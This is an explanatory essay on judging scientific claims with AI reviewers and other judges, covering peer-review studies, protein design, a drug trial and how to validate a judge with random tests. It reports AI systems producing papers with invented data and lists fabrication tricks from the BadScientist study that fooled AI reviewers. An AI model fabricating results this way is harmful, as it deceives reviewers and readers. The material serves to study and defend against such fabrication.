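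People can also have reason to trust a theory when it correctly predicts something nobody has observed yet. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory of gravity implied it should be. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated that planet's position. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of the position he calculated.

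Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, by 43 arcseconds a century. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody found one. This time the error was in Newton's theory, and Albert Einstein's general relativity explained the difference in 1915.

The two cases looked alike at the start. A theory T yields a prediction P only together with other assumptions, A₁, …, Aₙ, such as that the list of known planets is complete. If P is false, at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but logic doesn't show which, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906. When a proof checker rejects a proof, its error message usually shows which step failed, but an AI judge that learns of a failed prediction still has to work out whether the theory or another assumption is false.

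| Standard | Cost and delay | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof check | Usually minutes to hours of computing | The formal statement may not be the intended one |
| Experiment | Days for a simple laboratory test, years for a drug trial | Chance, faulty equipment or a measurement of the wrong thing |
| Replication | About as much again as the original experiment | Any fault that both experiments share |
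| Prediction | However long it takes to observe the predicted event | A false theory may make the same prediction |

### AI reviewers compared with people

Referees rarely repeat an experiment. They read the paper and decide whether the methods could support the conclusions, and an AI judge can do the same. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that AI reviews for AAAI-26, a large AI conference, cost less than $1 per paper. Respondents to an optional survey preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

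The Tokyo company Sakana AI built one of the best-known AI reviewers as part of the AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them, writes the papers and reviews them. The original reviewer, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), matched conference decisions on 70% of 500 papers. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), Yamada, Lange and colleagues tested a later version, which combines five reviews into one decision, on papers people had submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They compared its results with those of a 2021 experiment in which two committees at another conference, NeurIPS, independently judged the same set of NeurIPS submissions. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the two columns before it.

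| Reviewer | Accepted papers it would accept | Rejected papers it would reject | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (NeurIPS 2021) | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because they appeared too late to be in the model's training data. On these, the automated reviewer matched human reviewers overall, but it accepted more undeserving papers and rejected fewer deserving ones. Suppose only 10 of 100 papers deserve acceptance, which may be too high for a large batch of machine-written papers. At the error rates in the table, human reviewers would accept about 20 papers, including five that deserved it, while the automated reviewer would accept about 55, including eight that deserved it.

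Past decisions are also a weak standard. In 2021, one NeurIPS committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, so a reviewer could often disagree with a committee and still be right.

Outside researchers found that the 2024 reviewer erred in the other direction. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), they report that it rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted, and approved one that human reviewers had rejected. The same researchers also found wrong or invented numbers in four of the seven papers the system wrote, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026).

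Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the newer system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, whose reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and people had picked the three papers from a larger number. The team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

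### AI reviewers of AI-written papers

In October 2025 the Agents4Science conference brought AI authors and AI reviewers together on a larger scale. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. An AI system was the lead author of every paper. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48.

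Gemini was the most generous AI reviewer, with an average score of 4.23, compared with 3.0 for Claude and 2.30 for GPT-5. On the 79 papers that experts also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the authors had shown only the favourable ones.

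The AI reviewers also caught real mistakes, such as a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. In more than half of the submissions, a separate program flagged at least one reference as possibly invented. A careful reader can find faults like these without knowing what happened in the experiment.

No human expert reviewed the 174 papers that the AI reviewers turned down, so nobody knows how many good ones they missed. The scores measure only how far the AI reviewers agreed with experts about the papers they passed. To rely on the AI reviewers, the organisers would also need to know how often they turn down good papers.

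A smaller study avoided this problem by having people judge every report in the test. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five people judging each pair. An AI judge agreed with 68% of their individual verdicts and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. It agreed with individual people more often than they agreed with one another. Because the study used only ten pairs, the true rate of agreement with individual verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

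Neither study shows whether an AI reviewer's criticisms help an author. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, all with published human reviews. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. On a combined measure of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. This comparison probably favours the AI, because Kim and colleagues limited it to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine and so had more room for minor ones.

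About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, so adding an AI reviewer to a human panel can be worthwhile. Adding several is less useful, because two AI reviewers raised the same points more often than two people did (21% against 3%). In *LitReview Arena* (2026), AI judges of literature reviews agreed with each other even on qualities where they disagreed with experts.

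AI reviewers seem to be better at finding errors than at judging importance. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared Claude agents with human reviewers on 72 statistical projects. The agents caught programming and method errors that people had overlooked, but were worse at interpreting results and suggesting how to improve a model. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), the best of six AI reviewers would score a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 71% of the time. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared papers that ICLR chose for talks with those it chose only for posters. Human reviewers had rated the papers chosen for talks higher, but none of three AI models reproduced this distinction, which is the kind a judge of usefulness would need to make.

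### Papers with no experiments behind them

Jiang, Feng and colleagues' *BadScientist* (2025) tested AI reviewers on papers that deserved no credit. GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers without running any experiments. It invented the data, drew graphs from them and used up to five tricks to make the papers convincing. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers.

Jiang and colleagues used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set two pass marks. They set the strict mark so that about 32% of real submissions would pass, which was the conference's acceptance rate. They set the lenient mark at the score above which a real paper had at least a 50% chance of acceptance.

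| Trick | Passed the strict mark | Passed the lenient mark | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary improvements over earlier methods | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Comparisons chosen to favour the new method | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Elaborate but invented statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Highly polished presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35% | 54% | 34% |
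| All five | 52% | 69% | 52% |

At the strict pass mark, invented papers with extraordinary results passed about twice as often as real submissions. This is a particular danger for a judge of usefulness, because a producer that invents its results gains most by inventing the most useful ones, such as a cure for a disease rather than a slightly better test for it.

The reviewers often noticed that something was wrong and approved the paper anyway. Among the papers with extraordinary results, o3 raised integrity concerns about 38%, but gave a third of those a passing score. Jiang and colleagues then gave the reviewers a mixture of real and invented papers and told them to look for fabrication as they worked. Warnings rose from 57% to 86% of papers, but the share that passed the strict mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. When o3 only had to separate invented papers from real ones, it was right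 57% of the time. It flagged 98% of the invented papers, but also 84% of the real ones.

Newer models may do better, but some of the difficulty would remain. A skilled fabricator can write the same paper an honest scientist would have written, and a reviewer who sees only the paper cannot tell the difference. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of AI research systems in which auditors detected planted faults with 53.7% accuracy when they saw only the finished papers, and 81.5% when they also had records of how the systems had done the work. A dishonest producer could forge those records too, but it would have to make the code, logs and data agree, and a judge could rerun the code.

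Liu and colleagues also model mathematically what could happen if weak reviewing becomes common. Let x be the share of authors who write mainly to satisfy reviewers instead of exploring risky questions, and y the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. An author gains α + βy by writing to satisfy reviewers, and a reviewer gains γ + κx by relying on those signs. Authors and reviewers drift towards whichever behaviour benefits them more.

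When α = γ = −1 and β = κ = 2, authors and reviewers each gain from taking shortcuts only if more than half of the other group is taking them. If 40% of each group starts out taking shortcuts, both shares fall towards zero, but if 60% of each does, both rise towards 100%. The model isn't based on measurements, so it can't show which way any real field is heading. It does suggest that a temporary programme of careful audits could have a lasting effect if it pushed both groups below the tipping point.

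### A protein test and a drug trial

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes small proteins that GPT-6.2 designed to attach to five human proteins. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. Success varied by target, with 18 binders for the protein IL-17A and one for TrkA.

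AI judges had already chosen which designs the laboratory would make. One specialist model worked out the amino-acid sequences, then two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates. Of the designs that passed this filter, 10.9% worked in the laboratory. That rate doesn't show how much the filter helped, because the filtering came before any laboratory test. The judgement could be very good if only one in a thousand of the unfiltered designs would have worked.

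Comparing hit rates from different projects doesn't settle this either. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares the 10.9% with the 19% originally reported for RFdiffusion, a specialist design model, but hit rates also depend on how difficult the targets are and how the designs are filtered. When GPT-6 models only had to redesign the binding parts of existing antibody fragments, 128 of 182 designs bound.

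A protein could also bind to its target perfectly and still do nothing for a patient, or do harm. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no figures on how tightly the proteins bind, how strong their effects are or whether they are toxic.

The drug rentosertib has got much further. Insilico Medicine used AI to find this treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In an earlier trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 ml in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 ml in the placebo group. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

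Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that regulators normally require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The project began around 2019, so finding out whether it produced a useful medicine may take more than a decade in total.

People have to decide which molecules to make, which to try in animals and which to pay to test in patients. They can ask an AI judge to help with each decision, but it will be forecasting an outcome that may be years away. Developers can test its forecasts sooner against intermediate results, such as binding or lung capacity after 12 weeks, but these are weaker evidence of usefulness. A judge trained on binding alone, for example, would learn nothing about side effects.

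The backlog of untested ideas is likely to grow. Gusev and Bernal Neira had groups of AI agents work on several fields of research, and in one field the agents proposed laboratory experiments that nobody had yet run. Laboratories in which robots carry out experiments chosen by software could make some tests much cheaper, but they can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year because their disease progresses slowly.

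### Whether a theory has to be true

Instrumentalists hold that a scientific theory is a tool for making predictions and doesn't have to be true. The theologian Andreas Osiander gave an early statement of this view in his unsigned preface to Nicolaus Copernicus's 1543 book on the motion of the planets. He told readers that astronomers' hypotheses need not be true or even probable, as long as the calculations agreed with observation. Unlike James, instrumentalists don't have to redefine truth, because they claim only that science can be done without it.

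On this view, a judge could assess scientific theories only by their usefulness, regardless of whether they are true. That is much more plausible in science than in mathematics. Newton's theory of gravity and motion is strictly false, but engineers still use it to plan the paths of spacecraft. At 10 kilometres a second, its errors are typically around one part in a billion, and physicists know how they grow with speed.

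A false theorem seldom comes with such an estimate. Errors can also build up from one theorem to the next, whereas scientists can correct their conclusions along the way by comparing them with observations.

Scientific realists, who think science aims at truth, reply that a false theory's success would be a mystery. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. Instrumentalists can point to successful theories that turned out to be false. In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of a heat engine while thinking of heat as a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones. There is no such fluid, but engineers still use Carnot's limit. Realists can reply that Carnot was right about the part of his theory that mattered for this result.

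A judge doesn't need to take a side in this dispute, because both sides need observations. An instrumentalist values a theory for predicting what people will observe. The judge can't substitute its own predictions for those observations, because then any theory it believed would pass.

Past success isn't enough either, because a tool can fail in a new use. Clocks on GPS satellites run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground, which relativity predicts and Newton's theory does not. Without a correction, errors in position would build up by about 10 kilometres a day. A judge that scored Newton's theory on two centuries of practical use would have had little reason to expect the difference in clock rates, and engineers could confirm it only by putting a clock in orbit.

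### Ranking 100 designs when a laboratory can test ten

A few well-chosen observations can show how useful an AI judge is. Suppose a producer supplies 100 protein designs to a laboratory that can test only ten, and it tests the ten that an AI judge ranks highest. Suppose 11 of the 100 would bind, about the same proportion as in OpenAI's test. Ten designs picked at random would include 1.1 binders on average. The table shows how often random picks would do at least as well as the judge.

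| Binders among the judge's top ten | Chance that ten random picks would do at least as well |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% |

Four binders would therefore be good evidence that the judge can tell better designs from worse ones, while two would be weak evidence. If none of the ten binds, the judge could still be no worse than chance, because random picks would include no binders 29% of the time. But it is unlikely to be very good, because if each of its picks had a 40% chance of binding, all ten would fail only 0.6% of the time.

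This calculation assumes that 11 of the 100 designs would bind, which the laboratory can't know without testing the other 90. If the producer were so good that 40 would bind, ten random picks would also include four binders on average, and the judge would have added nothing. The laboratory can address this by using some of its tests on designs the judge did not choose.

For example, the laboratory could take ten batches of 100 designs and, from each batch, test the judge's top eight and two drawn at random from the other 92. Suppose 32 of the 80 top-ranked designs bind (40%), and two of the 20 random ones do (10%). The gap is 30 percentage points, though allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between about 8 and 43 points. So the judge is almost certainly helping, but the laboratory can't yet tell by how much.

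The results suggest that about 12% of all the designs would bind (0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 10%). At that rate, the laboratory would have needed about 260 random tests to find 32 binders, but with the judge it needed 80. The judge's help was therefore worth roughly the price of 180 tests.

If the laboratory had used all 100 tests on the judge's top-ranked designs, and they had kept binding at 40%, it would have found 40 binders instead of 34. In exchange for those six, the random tests show whether the judge is reliable and can find good designs that it wrongly rejected. If developers later train the judge on the results, the random tests also keep the training data from covering only the kinds of design it already rates highly.

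The same method would work for AI reviewers of papers. The organisers of Agents4Science could have sent human experts 20 of the 174 rejected papers, chosen at random, along with the 79 successful ones. A laboratory could also try to replicate a few experimental papers from each group. Replication would take longer than expert review, but good writing would not help a paper with invented data pass.
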